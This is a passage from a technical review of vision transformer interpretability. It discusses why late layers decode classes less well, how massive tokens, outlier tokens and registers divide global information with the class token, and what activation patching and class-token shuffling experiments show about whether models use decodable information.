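Layer 47 had the highest average, 78.1, compared with 76.9 for layer 41 and 75.9 for layer 50, the last layer. Almost all of the last layer's deficit came from reading text, and it was the best of the three at captioning, the task most similar to the model's pretraining. Documents may also have been rarer than photos in the pretraining data, so distribution shift could explain some of the loss in reading.

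Experiments with a smaller encoder help explain the pattern. Bolya and colleagues improved the pretraining recipe step by step, which raised the best layer's detection score by almost 10 points, but the last layer's score stopped improving early in the process. They suggest that the last six layers act as a decoder that turns general features into the single vector needed to match a caption.

They then built a final version of the large encoder by removing its last three layers and training the rest with a language model. Its last layer was then the best one for every category of language task, including finding an object from a description, even though the new training data contained no examples of that task. As with fine-tuning a ViT, this changes the training data as well as the objective. But the improvement on a task missing from the new data suggests that the training made features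 from the middle layers available at the last layer.

Skean and colleagues' narrower explanation, that training a model to predict in sequence causes the decline in later layers, now looks unlikely. Bolya and colleagues' encoder shows the decline without such training. In the 15-model study, using the best layer and position improved AIMv2-L, which is trained to predict in sequence, by only 1.8 points on average, compared with 4.4 for the supervised ViT-L.

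The broader explanation, based on the training objective, accounts for the COCO results and fits Walmer and colleagues' finding that BEiT's last layers, which reconstruct hidden patches, separate classes less well than earlier ones. Distribution shift accounts for the effect of increasing damage when the task stays the same. The two causes probably work together, because training adapts the last layers to the distinctions its objective requires, on the kinds of image it provides. A probe on those layers can be less accurate if its task or its images differ from those used in training.

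### Harder to read or erased

Neither explanation implies that the last layers erase the class. Probe accuracy can fall for other reasons, and the results for Act and FC2 contain a clear example. On CIFAR-10, probes on FC2 reached 89.98% at their best layer, while probes on Act never exceeded 85.30%. Yet the block computes FC2 from Act with a fixed linear map. If $a$ is the activation, $Wa + c$ is FC2, and a probe on FC2 has weights $V$ and offset $d$, then

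$$V(Wa + c) + d = (VW)\,a + (Vc + d)$$

The right-hand side is a linear probe on Act that makes exactly the same predictions. A probe with 89.98% accuracy therefore existed at Act, but the fitting procedure didn't find it. The same happened on flowers and pets. On flowers, the probe may have overfitted because it had 3,072 inputs and only ten training images per class. A shortage of labels seems less likely to be the reason on CIFAR-10. There, the optimiser may have stopped too early, or the penalty on large weights may have been too strong.

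Late layers can also make a class harder to decode by reducing the differences that distinguish it. Odonnat and colleagues mention neural collapse, in which a classifier's last layers draw the representations of each training class towards a single point, shrinking differences that don't help to separate those classes. Suppose a direction gives 1 for one kind of flower and −1 for another at layer 8, but 0.01 and −0.01 at layer 12. The flowers are still distinguishable, but a probe needs a weight 100 times larger to produce the same scores, which makes a squared penalty on that weight 10,000 times larger. Rescaling each feature solves this if one feature carries only this difference, but not if larger variation in the same features hides it.

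In the zero-shot setting, the probe is trained on clean images and tested on damaged ones. It can fail even when the class is still easy to decode, because noise may shift the activations relative to the boundary the probe learned. The experiment therefore shows in which layers a boundary learned from clean images still works on damaged ones, but not which layers lose the class information.

Class information may also be in tokens that the probe doesn't use. In the earlier study, the best probe on a ViT-B's class token was 63.35% accurate on images with speckle noise and 34.90% accurate on sketches. The later study reached 70.6% and 42.4% with averaged patch tokens from the same type of model. The two studies also prepared the images and features differently, so the choice of token may not explain the whole gap.

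The last layers may still discard some information, since training doesn't force them to keep details irrelevant to the objective. To test this, researchers could train probes on all the tokens of a middle layer and of the last layer, with increasing numbers of labelled images. If the accuracy gap between the layers closed as labels were added, the class would only be harder to read from the last layer. If the gap remained even with many labels and nonlinear probes, the last layers would more likely have erased the information.

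## How the class token and patch tokens divide the information in large pretrained models

The choice of token to probe matters especially in large pretrained models, where some patch tokens largely stop representing their own part of the image.

Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, compared the different kinds of token in CLIP ViT-L/14, which has 24 layers and divides an image into 256 patches. At each layer, they averaged the tokens of each kind and trained a linear probe to predict ImageNet classes from each average. The class token gave lower accuracy than the average of the ordinary patch tokens in the middle layers, and overtook it only in the last layers. The paper shows the accuracies only in a graph, so the size of the difference is less clear than which token is ahead.

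This comparison favours the patches somewhat, because averaging many tokens cancels much of their local detail. A single ordinary patch token might do worse than the class token. But Raghu and colleagues also averaged the patches, and in their ViT the average merely matched the class token until the last several layers. In CLIP the average does better than the class token, so a probe on the class token alone underestimates what the middle layers contain.

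### Massive tokens and their reserves

Lu and colleagues did not count two groups of patch tokens as ordinary. In a typical image, two or three patch tokens, which they call massive tokens, become extremely long vectors and attract a large share of the attention from all the others. When the researchers masked the massive tokens so that no token could attend to them, other patch tokens became massive in a roughly fixed order. They call these artifact tokens. Artifact tokens are not extremely long while the original massive tokens are present.

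To find both groups, the researchers ran CLIP up to layer 13 (counting from 0) and looked for patches that the class token attended to more than it attended to itself. They masked these patches from layer 9 onwards, ran the layers again, and repeated this until no new ones appeared. Attention in layers 9 and 10 determines which candidates become massive, partly because the candidates suppress one another's growth. The MLPs in layers 11 and 12 then produce most of the increase in length.

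The effect of removing these tokens depends on the layer. Masking them before they formed didn't affect how well CLIP matched images to captions, because other tokens replaced them. Removing both groups just after they formed made the matching considerably worse. Replacing them with nearby ordinary tokens in the final layers improved the matching, and CLIP ranked the right image first for 37.5% of COCO captions, up from 35.3%. CLIP's ImageNet accuracy rose only from 75.96% to 76.26%, and DINOv2's stayed at 78.62%.

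Lu and colleagues argue that massive and artifact tokens draw the class token's attention away from useful patches. The gains support this for the final layers, but they don't show that these tokens cause the class token's deficit in the middle layers, where removing them made performance worse.

### Why some patches hold global information

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues had already studied unusually long patch tokens, which they call outliers, in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023). In the largest DINOv2 model, which has 40 layers, most patch tokens had a length below 100 at the output, but 2.37% were longer than 150. These outliers began to stand out around layer 15. They appeared only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

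Outliers tend to lie on patches that closely resemble their neighbours, such as plain background. Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single tokens to find out what information each token contains. The table gives the probes' accuracies in per cent.

| Task | Class token | Ordinary patch token | Outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch | – | 41.7 | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | 86.0 | 65.8 | 69.0 |
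| Places205 (scenes) | 66.4 | 53.1 | 55.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5 | 81.3 | 93.7 |
| Aircraft types | 87.3 | 17.1 | 79.1 |
| Car models | 91.5 | 10.8 | 85.2 |

Outliers reveal less than ordinary tokens about their own position and the pixels of their patch, but more about the image as a whole. Darcet and colleagues conclude that large models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store, process and retrieve global information. Discarding the local content of a patch of sky surrounded by sky loses little information, since its neighbours contain nearly the same thing.

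Outlier tokens' advantage over ordinary tokens ranges from 74 points on car models to 2 on Places205. Distinguishing types of car or aircraft requires fine detail that most patches lack, but the number of labelled images may matter too. ImageNet and Places205 each have more than a million, while the aircraft set has only about 100 per type. The 17% accuracy on aircraft may therefore understate the class information in ordinary tokens, as with Raghu and colleagues' ten-image probes.

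*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated much of this work and confirmed that outliers in the largest DINOv2 model tend to occur in redundant patches. But it also found outliers in smaller models, including DeiT-III small and the base version of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, so size alone doesn't explain them. Training matters as well, since Lu and colleagues found no massive tokens in a large MAE model.

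Baxevanakis and colleagues also showed that a patch token can attract a lot of attention without having an unusually large norm, as in the large version of DINOv2. They use "artifact" for any anomalous spot in a map of attention or token norms, while Darcet and colleagues use it for the high-norm tokens themselves. Neither meaning matches Lu and colleagues' dormant reserves.

It is less certain that the long tokens in CLIP store global information for other tokens to retrieve. When one token attends to another, it receives the other's value vector, a linear transformation of that token. Lu and colleagues found that massive tokens, once formed, have much smaller value vectors than average, and Darcet and colleagues noticed that OpenCLIP's outliers disappear from a map of its value vectors. Tokens that attend to these patches may therefore receive very little from them, in which case the long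 tokens mainly absorb attention. For DINOv2, the probes show that outliers contain global information, but not that other tokens retrieve it.

### What registers change

Darcet and colleagues proposed adding a few learned tokens, called registers, to the input. Like the class token, a register starts out identical for every image and goes through every block, but the model discards it at the output. Four registers increase computation by less than 2%.

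Models trained with registers had no outliers among their patch tokens. In DINOv2, the registers became the long tokens instead. A probe for aircraft types shows where the information went:

| Model | Class token | Ordinary patch token | Outlier | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No registers | 84.6% | 15.5% | 73.3% | – |
| One register | 85.2% | 14.5% | – | 71.1% |

Classification from the register is almost as accurate as it was from the outliers, and accuracy from the other tokens hardly changes. Cleaner patch tokens can still help a lot with finding objects. When an algorithm used patch features to locate objects without labels, its success rate on one set of photos rose from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2 but fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%, with OpenCLIP.

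Registers can be added after training. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the outliers to a small set of neurons and moves their effect to an extra token in an already trained model. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) reports that a probe on such a token is almost as accurate on ImageNet as a probe on the class token.

Trained registers may, however, function differently from the outliers they replace. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) links register features more strongly to high-level concepts, and outlier features more strongly to structure and texture. Removing the register features also disrupted the model's representations much more than removing the outlier features. These findings are compatible with the similar scores on aircraft, because two tokens can give the same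 accuracy on one task and still differ in the other information they contain.

### Whether the class token still summarises the patches

Researchers often explain a ViT's output with a map of the last layer's attention from the class token to the patches. Such a map is informative only if the output depends mainly on the information the class token receives from the patches in that layer. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested this condition in four DINOv2 models with registers, ranging from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters.

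Leaving out the class token's attention to itself, the last attention step gives it

$$o = \sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i + \sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j v_j$$

where $a$ is the attention to a token and $v$ is that token's value vector. Lappe and Giese set one group's attention to zero, so that the output depended only on the other group. They then used CKA to compare this restricted output with the normal one.

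By this measure, the patches alone gave almost the same output as the full model in the small and base models, but the match was much worse in the larger models. In the giant model, the output based on registers was closer to the full model's output than the output based on patches was. The large and giant models also attended more to registers than to patches, although the giant model's preference varied widely from image to image.

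Lappe and Giese also trained a classifier on the normal output, with one image per class, and tested it on the restricted outputs. It did poorly on the patch-based output of the two larger models. They conclude that these models don't extract class information from the patches at this point. But because the classifier was trained on the normal output, the patches could contribute class information in directions it doesn't use. Training a probe on the patch-based output would test this.

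The experiment also covers only the last attention step. Registers, like the class token, get all their information about the image from the patches, so the giant model's class token still summarises the patches, but mostly as they were in earlier layers. The last attention map does not show that earlier transfer. For one photo, the patches' contribution had a cosine similarity of −0.009 with the layer's total output, so a map of those patches explains very little of the result.

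Removing the registers doesn't restore the link. In the original giant DINOv2, which has none, the class token carried forward by the skip connection has a much larger norm than what the last layer adds from the patches. One layer before the end, the class token is already similar to its final form. In the three smaller models, it changes sharply in the last layer. A late jump in class-token probe results may therefore be less typical of very large models.

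### Where the two kinds of token separate

Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, looked for the point inside a block where class and patch tokens become different. They measured the cosine similarity between the two before and after each step in DINOv2's ViT-L, averaged over 1,000 images and all the blocks. The attention step and the MLP made the tokens more similar, but the LayerNorm before attention sharply reduced their similarity, to about zero or below. The same happened in DINOv2 with registers and in DeiT-III, and the effect was strongest in the early blocks and near the end.

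LayerNorm can separate the class token from patch tokens even though it applies the same gains to both. Suppose the class token is (10, 1, 0) and a patch token is (10, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.99 because they share a large first number. If the gain multiplies that number by 0.05 and leaves the others unchanged, the tokens become (0.5, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 1), with a similarity of 0.2. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which this example leaves out. Marouani and colleagues found that some of the largest dimensions are used almost entirely by one kind of token, especially in deeper layers.

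In this example, the difference existed before LayerNorm, which only made it more visible. Lappe and Giese found a similar effect in the longest register of the giant model. Its vectors for different images had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 because a few huge dimensions dominated them. LayerNorm scales those dimensions down before attention, so the register can still pass on image-specific information.

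Marouani and colleagues argue that the model wastes capacity separating tokens that share weights. They therefore trained versions of DINOv2's ViT-L in which the class token and the patch tokens have separate normalisation layers in every block. Some versions also have separate projections for the queries, keys and values, only in the first third of the blocks. The two kinds of token still attend to each other. All these models use learned biases on the keys and values to prevent outliers without adding registers.

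| Separate weights | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 64.5 | 1.232 |
| Normalisation | 85.1% | 65.6 | 1.178 |
| Projections | 85.4% | 64.7 | 1.211 |
| Both | 85.2% | 66.6 | 1.165 |

The segmentation score measures how well predicted regions overlap with the true ones, averaged over three datasets. Separating the normalisation provides about half of the gain and adds 0.05% to the parameters. Separating the projections helps little on its own. Combining the two adds 8% to the parameters but no extra computation when the model runs. Using separate weights throughout the second half of the network cancelled the segmentation gain from separate normalisation.

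ImageNet accuracy, measured from the class token, didn't improve. Shared weights therefore seem to harm the patch tokens but not the class token. The benefit of separate weights also depends on training. A supervised DeiT-III improved on segmentation at the base size but not at the large size. Its training has no objective for the patch tokens, and its segmentation score peaked midway and then fell.

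Touvron and colleagues' CaiT separates the two kinds of token more completely, by adding the class token only for the last two layers. Lappe and Giese recommend a design like this, without registers or a class token in the hidden layers, to make attention maps easier to interpret. But when Marouani and colleagues trained CaiT with DINOv2's method, its ImageNet accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 85.3% for the ordinary design. With the learned biases, the gap shrank to 0.2 points, so such a design may reduce accuracy only slightly.

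### Whether the class token passes information to the patches

These experiments mostly concern what the class token receives. Tong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *FlowCut*, argue that it also passes the information it gathers from the whole image on to the patches. They studied the image encoders of vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, to find out which patch tokens these models can discard.

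Tong and colleagues identified the token that each token attends to most. In early layers, patches attended mainly to their neighbours and the class token, while the class token attended broadly. In deep layers, the patches and the class token all attended most to the same few "hub" tokens. Tong and colleagues inferred that the class token must have passed information about distant patches to each patch, since the patches had little direct access to that information.

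This inference is weak because a patch can give its largest attention weight to the class token and still give much of its attention to other patches. For example, it could give 10% of its attention to the class token and 0.1% to each of 500 distant patches, which would together receive half of its attention. Information can also spread from neighbour to neighbour over several layers.

Massive tokens may also explain the shared focus on hubs. In CLIP, they attract attention from all the other tokens from about layer 11 onwards, and Tong and colleagues found that attention became concentrated fastest between layers 11 and 15. If their hubs are massive tokens, patches may attend to them because of the hubs' own properties, without guidance from the class token. Tong and colleagues also found that some tokens with high attention have small value vectors, so attention is an unreliable measure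 of how much information moves.

On LLaVA-1.5, the pruning method keeps 64 of 576 patch tokens and retains 96.0% of the average performance. This supports using the class token's attention, together with the method's other measures, to choose useful patches, but it doesn't require a relay.

Vilas and colleagues obtained the opposite result by intervention. When they cut the attention between patch tokens and the class token, the patches' class identifiability stayed the same. The two studies differ in more than method:

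| | Tong and colleagues | Vilas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | image encoders of vision-language models | ViT-B/32 classifier |
| Patch tokens | 576 in LLaVA-1.5 | 49 |
| Information in question | any information about distant patches | the image's class |
| Evidence | attention patterns | cutting attention |

The intervention is much better evidence, but it covers only that model and class information. Patches may be able to exchange enough information directly when there are 49 large ones, but relaying it through the class token could be more useful when there are 576 small ones. The class token could also pass on something other than the class, such as the layout of the scene. In CLIP's layers 9 and 10, the tokens about to become massive attend strongly to the class token, so some of its information could enter the patches there. But these tokens have small value vectors, so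 they probably don't pass much of it on.

Researchers could test this in CLIP by stopping the patches from attending to the class token in the layers before the hubs form, then training new probes on the patch tokens to detect the class and the contents of distant parts of the image. As a control, they should block the same amount of attention to random patches, because removing any attention can disrupt the model.

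A more precise version would keep the attention weights but replace the class token's value vectors with those from another image. The patches would still receive any signal from the class token that is the same for every image. If they began to encode the other image's contents, the class token would be passing on image-specific information. Researchers could also block direct attention between distant patches, and attention to hubs and registers, while leaving the route through the class token open. If probes could still recover the contents of distant patches, but not after the class token's route was blocked too, this would show that the class token relays information between patches.

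## Whether the model uses what can be decoded

Probes can't show whether a model uses the information they find. In Vilas and colleagues' tests, probe scores didn't predict which tokens mattered to the model's decision. A direct test is to replace a token inside the network, run the remaining layers and see whether the answer changes.

Two sets of experiments replaced the class token at different depths with the class token of another image. In both, the class token in the middle layers contained much of the information needed for the answer, yet replacing it there hardly affected the output. The model may still use this information, because the patch tokens may also contain it and the model may copy it from them into the class token again.

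### Swapping tokens between two images

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared linear probes with activation patching in a ViT that counts objects. Activation patching, which has nothing to do with image patches, uses a source image and a target image. Let $h_{s,i}^\ell$ and $h_{t,i}^\ell$ be token $i$ at layer $\ell$ for the source and the target. The researcher runs the model on the target as far as layer $\ell$, makes the replacement

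$$h_{t,i}^\ell \leftarrow h_{s,i}^\ell$$

and runs the remaining layers as usual. If the output moves towards the model's answer for the source, the replaced token has a causal influence on the prediction.

Huang and Chang fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ViT-B/32 to choose a count from 1 to 10. They generated 1,000 images, 100 for each count, and kept a quarter for testing. The images contain black squares that fill one patch and black rectangles that fill three. Every patch is either completely black or empty, so swapping whole tokens can add or remove an object. The model can't just count black patches, because three of them may be one rectangle or three separate squares. It reached 100% accuracy on the training and test images.

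In the main example, the source and target images differ by one object. One image contains a square and a rectangle, and the model answers 2. The other contains only the square, in the same place, and the model answers 1. Huang and Chang made six swaps between these images at every layer and measured the difference between the logits for 2 and 1.

| Token copied | Copied from | Copied into | Change in answer | Layers where this happens |
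|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | two-object image | one-object image | 1 to 2 | early |
| Empty patches in the rectangle's place | one-object image | two-object image | 2 to 1 | early |
| Square | two-object image | one-object image | 1 to 2 | middle |
| Square | one-object image | two-object image | 2 to 1 | middle |
| Class token | two-object image | one-object image | 1 to 2 | final |
| Class token | one-object image | two-object image | 2 to 1 | final |

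The most surprising result comes from copying the token for the square, which is in the same position in both images. The copy doesn't add or remove an object, yet copying the square's middle-layer token from the two-object image into the one-object image makes the model answer 2. By that depth, attention has brought information about the rest of the image into the token, and the later layers use it.

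### What the architecture guarantees

Some of these effects follow from the design of a ViT. Before the first block, a patch token contains only its own pixels and position. Copying the rectangle's tokens at that point is the same as drawing the rectangle in the image, so the answer has to change. The square's token and the class token are still identical in the two images, so swapping either can't have an effect.

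After the last block, the class head uses only the class token. Copying it transfers the whole answer, while copying patch tokens does nothing.

| Token copied | Effect before block 1 | Effect after block 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | complete | none |
| Square | none | none |
| Class token | none | complete |

The class token's influence must therefore rise from zero to total somewhere in the network. Huang and Chang found that in their model this rise happens only in the final layers. They also found that the square has influence in the middle layers. This is an empirical result, because the architecture rules out the square's influence in the first and last layers but doesn't require it in between.

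The architecture guarantees only part of the loss of influence in late patch tokens. In an example with four objects, swapping object tokens no longer worked by layer 9, counting from 0. Layers 10 and 11 could still have carried the copied information to the class token, so the architecture doesn't explain the failure at layer 9.

Swapping the class token also tests the patch tokens, because the model then has the source's class token and all 49 of the target's patch tokens. After swaps in the middle layers, the model still gave the target's answer, so the patch tokens determined the output when the two conflicted. The answer followed the source's class token only when the swap was made in the final layers, where all the patch tokens together could no longer override it.

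The class-token swap makes the final-layer result for object patches more convincing. Swapping one object's token would be a weak test by itself, because by the final layer the count is also easy to decode from background patches, so the model would still have many copies of the original count. The class-token swap leaves all those copies in place, and they still don't restore the target's answer.

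### Counts that are hard to decode

To measure decodability, Huang and Chang trained linear probes to predict the count from one object patch, one background patch or the class token of each image. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. Accuracy was low in the early layers for all three kinds of token.

Probes on the class token exceeded 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but swapping the token there didn't change the model's answer. Swapping the object patch tokens in the middle layers did change it, even though probes on those tokens were still inaccurate. In the final layers, the object patch probes also exceeded 90%, but swapping the tokens no longer changed the answer.

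The mismatch in the middle layers may be smaller than it looks, because the probe has to choose between ten counts, while the swap in the main example only has to change the model's output from 1 to 2 or back. A token that distinguishes one object from several could do this reliably and still carry little information about the exact number. A probe trained only to distinguish one object from two would give a fairer comparison.

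The probes were also trained on only 750 images, with 768 inputs per image. With so few examples, a linear classifier can usually fit even random labels, so it can fit the training data without finding the count. Object patches differ in position and shape, which also makes the count harder to isolate. As with the ten-image probes of Raghu and colleagues, the low accuracy is a lower limit on what a linear readout could recover.

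Further swaps used images with three or four objects. In the table, "source" and "target" give the number of objects in each image, and layer numbering starts from 0.

| Source | Target | Object tokens copied | Highest answer | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 (a rectangle) | rectangle | 2 | 7–8 |
| 3 | 2 (two squares) | both squares | 3 | 6–9 |
| 4 | 1 (a rectangle) | rectangle | 2 | 6–8 |
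| 4 | 1 (a rectangle) | rectangle and one square | 3 | 6–7 |

Copying the rectangle and two squares from the four-object image never produced an answer of 4. Huang and Chang conclude that object tokens in the middle layers contain only an inaccurate count, which agrees with the probe results.

The answers could also be compromises between the source and target counts. The copied tokens come from the source, but the class token and the other patches still come from the target, and the class token already contains a fairly accurate count in the middle layers. An answer of 2 may therefore be a compromise between a source count of 3 and a target count of 1, even if the copied tokens represent 3 exactly. In the table, only the swap where source and target differed by one object restored the full count.

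Huang and Chang suggest that attention in the middle layers is still moving count information from the object patches to the class token. Anything copied into the class token at that stage would have little effect, because more information about the target is still arriving. By the final layers, the answer in the class token is settled. They describe this account as preliminary. The swap results are consistent with it, but they don't identify which attention heads move this information.

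The experiment is also small, with one trained model, 1,000 artificial images and 20 pairs of images for the swaps. The test accuracy of 100% is less impressive for images with one object. If the rectangles always lie flat, only 84 different images of this kind exist, so the 100 in the dataset must include duplicates, and some probably appear in both the training and test sets.

A single patch token can represent an entire square in these images, but a dog in a photo usually covers many patches, so copying only one of them in a swap would probably have less effect.

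### Shuffled class tokens in five models

*Lab Note*, an informal and unreviewed blog post from January 2026, randomly shuffled the class tokens of a batch of 128 ImageNet photos at one layer, ran the remaining layers and measured the accuracy of the final output. On average, only about one image per batch would keep its own class token, so almost every image continued with the token of a different image.

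Each shuffled token is a real class token from the right layer, so its length and direction are typical. Shuffling is therefore less disruptive than setting the token to zero, which could hurt the model's performance simply because no such vector occurred in training.

The author tested five models of Base size, which compute their answers from different tokens:

| Model | Tokens used for the final answer |
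|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | class token |
| BEiT | class token, depending on the settings |
| DeiT | class token and distillation token, averaged |
| DINOv2 | class token joined to the mean of the patches |
| CLIP | mean of the patches |

DeiT has a distillation token, a second learned token trained to imitate another network. ViT-B/16 and DeiT came with trained classifiers, but the author trained new linear classifiers for BEiT, DINOv2 and CLIP.

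In all five models, linear probes on the class token became gradually more accurate with depth. But shuffling the class tokens reduced the accuracy of the output only in the last layers, and in CLIP it had little effect at any layer. The author concludes that the models never use the class information in early class tokens.

CLIP can't support this conclusion in the same way as the other models, because the classifier in this experiment doesn't use CLIP's class token. Accuracy stayed flat when the patches were given another image's class token, which suggests that the pooled patches don't depend on class information from that token. This agrees with Vilas and colleagues' result from cutting attention between the class token and the patches. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because the pooled patches gave poor accuracy to begin with, and a probe on the last layer's class token did better.

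Because the extra tokens in DeiT and DINOv2 could also hide damage to the class token, the author repeated the shuffling with classifiers that used only the class token. Leaving out the patch average lowered DINOv2's accuracy by a similar amount whichever layer was shuffled. Leaving out the distillation token affected DeiT's accuracy only when the later layers were shuffled. With only the class token, accuracy fell to chance in every model except CLIP when the last layer was shuffled. The architecture guarantees this drop, so it is a useful check that the shuffling worked.

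All six models in the two studies are Base-sized, and the result could differ in larger ones. In the giant DINOv2 that Lappe and Giese studied, the class token was already similar to its final form one layer before the end. Shuffling might start to matter at an earlier relative depth there.

For ViT-B/16, the layer probes were much more accurate than the model's own class head in the earlier layers, which suggests that the model changes how the class token represents the class. At layer 5, the head ranked the correct class first for only about 10% of images, but the class identifiability score was about 95%, which means the correct class was about 50 places from the top on average.

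The class token at layer 5 therefore already contains information that narrows down the possible classes considerably, in a form that the head can use. Because the residual stream is a sum, substituting another image's token should push the final scores towards the wrong class unless later blocks cancel that token's contribution or add a much larger one. The second possibility fits Raghu and colleagues' finding that the class token changes mostly in the late blocks.

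### Unused, outweighed or redundant

A model can use information from the class token even if shuffling class tokens between images never changes the answer. Suppose a positive score means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". At layer 6, the class token has a score of 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The later blocks use the patches to add 3 for cats and −3 for dogs. Giving a cat image the class token from a dog image lowers the final score from 4 to 2, so the answer is still "cat".

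A cat photo normally ends with a score of 4. Replacing its class token at layer 6 with one from a dog photo lowers the score to 2, which still means "cat". Accuracy stays at 100%, even though the early class token's contribution changed from 1 to −1. For an unclear photo, where the later blocks add only 0.5, the same swap would change the score from 1.5 to −0.5 and the answer from "cat" to "dog". Measuring the change in the logits would reveal the early token's contribution even when accuracy stays the same.

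The class token and the patches may also be redundant, meaning that they contain the same information and the model needs only one of them. The next table compares two invented models. One does not use the class token from layer 6. The other normally uses the patches, but switches to the class token if the patches contain no useful information.

| Information removed at layer 6 | Model that ignores the class token | Model with a fallback |
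|---|---|---|
| None | correct | correct |
| From the class token | correct | correct |
| From the patch tokens | wrong | correct |
| From both | wrong | wrong |

Shuffling only the class token gives the same result for both models. To distinguish them, a researcher also has to weaken the information in the patches. Neither study did this, so "not used" is a stronger conclusion than the shuffling experiment supports.

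*Lab Note*, an informal follow-up from February 2026, tested how quickly the class token recovers after the class tokens are shuffled at one layer. It used the same ViT-B/16 with Tiny ImageNet and measured the class token's accuracy at every layer, using probes trained on the unshuffled model.

Probe accuracy fell close to chance at the shuffled layer. In the last layers, probes were fairly accurate even when the shuffle was just one layer earlier. A single late block can evidently restore most of the class information to the class token, and it must get that information from the patches. Shuffling also had fairly little effect on probes in the earliest layers. In the middle layers, a shuffle several layers earlier could still reduce accuracy.

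These results led the author to the more moderate view that the network does use information from the class tokens, but that the same information is spread widely enough for the network to undo the effect of a shuffle. On this view, a probe on a middle-layer class token indicates the final answer because both depend on the patch tokens.

The recovery is good evidence of redundancy, but the sensitivity in the middle layers is less clear evidence that the model uses what the probes decode. Each block adds its update to the existing class token, so part of the other image's token remains in the sum. That remainder could lower a probe's accuracy a few layers later even if no attention or MLP step responded to it. The probes were also trained only on unshuffled tokens. New probes trained after the shuffle could learn to ignore the other image's contribution and might still decode the correct class.

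### Substitute class tokens in DINOv2

The author also measured how much class information a single block could collect from the patches, testing each of the last four blocks of DINOv2-B (layers 8 to 11, counting from 0). The model ran normally up to the chosen block. The author then replaced the class token with a substitute sampled from a learned distribution, ran the block, and used a small MLP to predict the class from the resulting token.

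The substitute contains no information about the image when it enters the block, so any information the MLP receives about the image must have come from the other tokens. Another version keeps the original class token alongside the substitute, so the substitute could take information from that token too.

Replacing the class token gave slightly higher accuracy than keeping it. The original token therefore added little or nothing that the substitute couldn't get from the patches. This is further evidence that the class information is redundant, at least for a readout that takes one block.

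The author also trained an MLP on the original class token after it passed through the block normally. The substitutes were much more accurate than the original token in the earlier of the four layers, but less accurate in the later ones. In those later layers, the original token collected information from the patches at least as well as a substitute trained to do so.

The early advantage doesn't show that DINOv2's class token is useless in those layers. The author trained the distribution of substitutes to help the MLP identify ImageNet classes immediately after that block. The class token has several more blocks to collect information and wasn't trained for classification that early. A substitute is closer to an early exit with its own attention step, which can find class information that the class token hasn't yet collected.

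The numbers are also preliminary, because the author hadn't tuned the training settings and accuracy was still improving when training stopped. Most runs started from weights learned at layer 10, which helped in the earlier layers but worsened the readout from the original class token at layer 11. The size of the differences between layers therefore depends partly on the starting weights.

### What each kind of evidence supports

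Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, provide a useful way to separate these claims. They write about language models, but their argument applies to ViTs too. They use Judea Pearl's three levels of causal questions: whether two things occur together, whether changing one changes the other, and whether a change would have altered the outcome in a particular case. Evidence at one level isn't enough to answer a question at the next.

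The table applies these levels to Huang and Chang's class token.

| Question | Evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the token vary with the count? | accurate probe | whether later layers use it |
| Does changing the token change the answer? | swaps over a set of images | whether other tokens could do the same job |
| Would this image have had a different answer with a different token? | a claim about one image, with everything else specified | whether the same is true of other images |

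A probe on a middle-layer class token can predict the model's final answer even if the token has no effect on that answer, because the patches may supply the count to both. Swapping the class token tests whether it has an effect, since the swap changes the token without changing the patches.

According to Joshi and colleagues, activation patching can show that changing a component is enough to change a model's behaviour, but not that the behaviour depends on that component alone. They recommend making swaps in both directions. Huang and Chang copied tokens from the two-object image into the one-object image, and vice versa. In the middle layers, copying the square's token could both raise and lower the count. Swapping in both directions still can't rule out another component that takes over when the first is missing.

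Wording can also make a result appear stronger than it is. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on the inner workings of models, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence supported. That figure depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers apply to any information a probe can decode and others only to information the model uses.

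The shuffling experiment supports a more limited claim than the blog post makes. In the models whose answers depend on the class token, replacing it at one early or middle layer had little effect on average accuracy for the ImageNet photos tested. Some answers could change even if the average didn't, since a shuffle may correct the answer for one photo and spoil it for another. The share of photos whose top class changes would be a better measure.

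Joshi and colleagues consider questions about a single case the hardest to answer because one must specify what else stays fixed. In a deterministic ViT, rerunning a photo with a particular replacement token shows exactly how that replacement changes the output for that photo. It is harder to choose the replacement that best represents a class token without class information, and a model could respond differently to each option. Another photo's token contains evidence for the wrong class, a token of zeros is unlike anything in training, and an average token may also be unlike any real photo's token.
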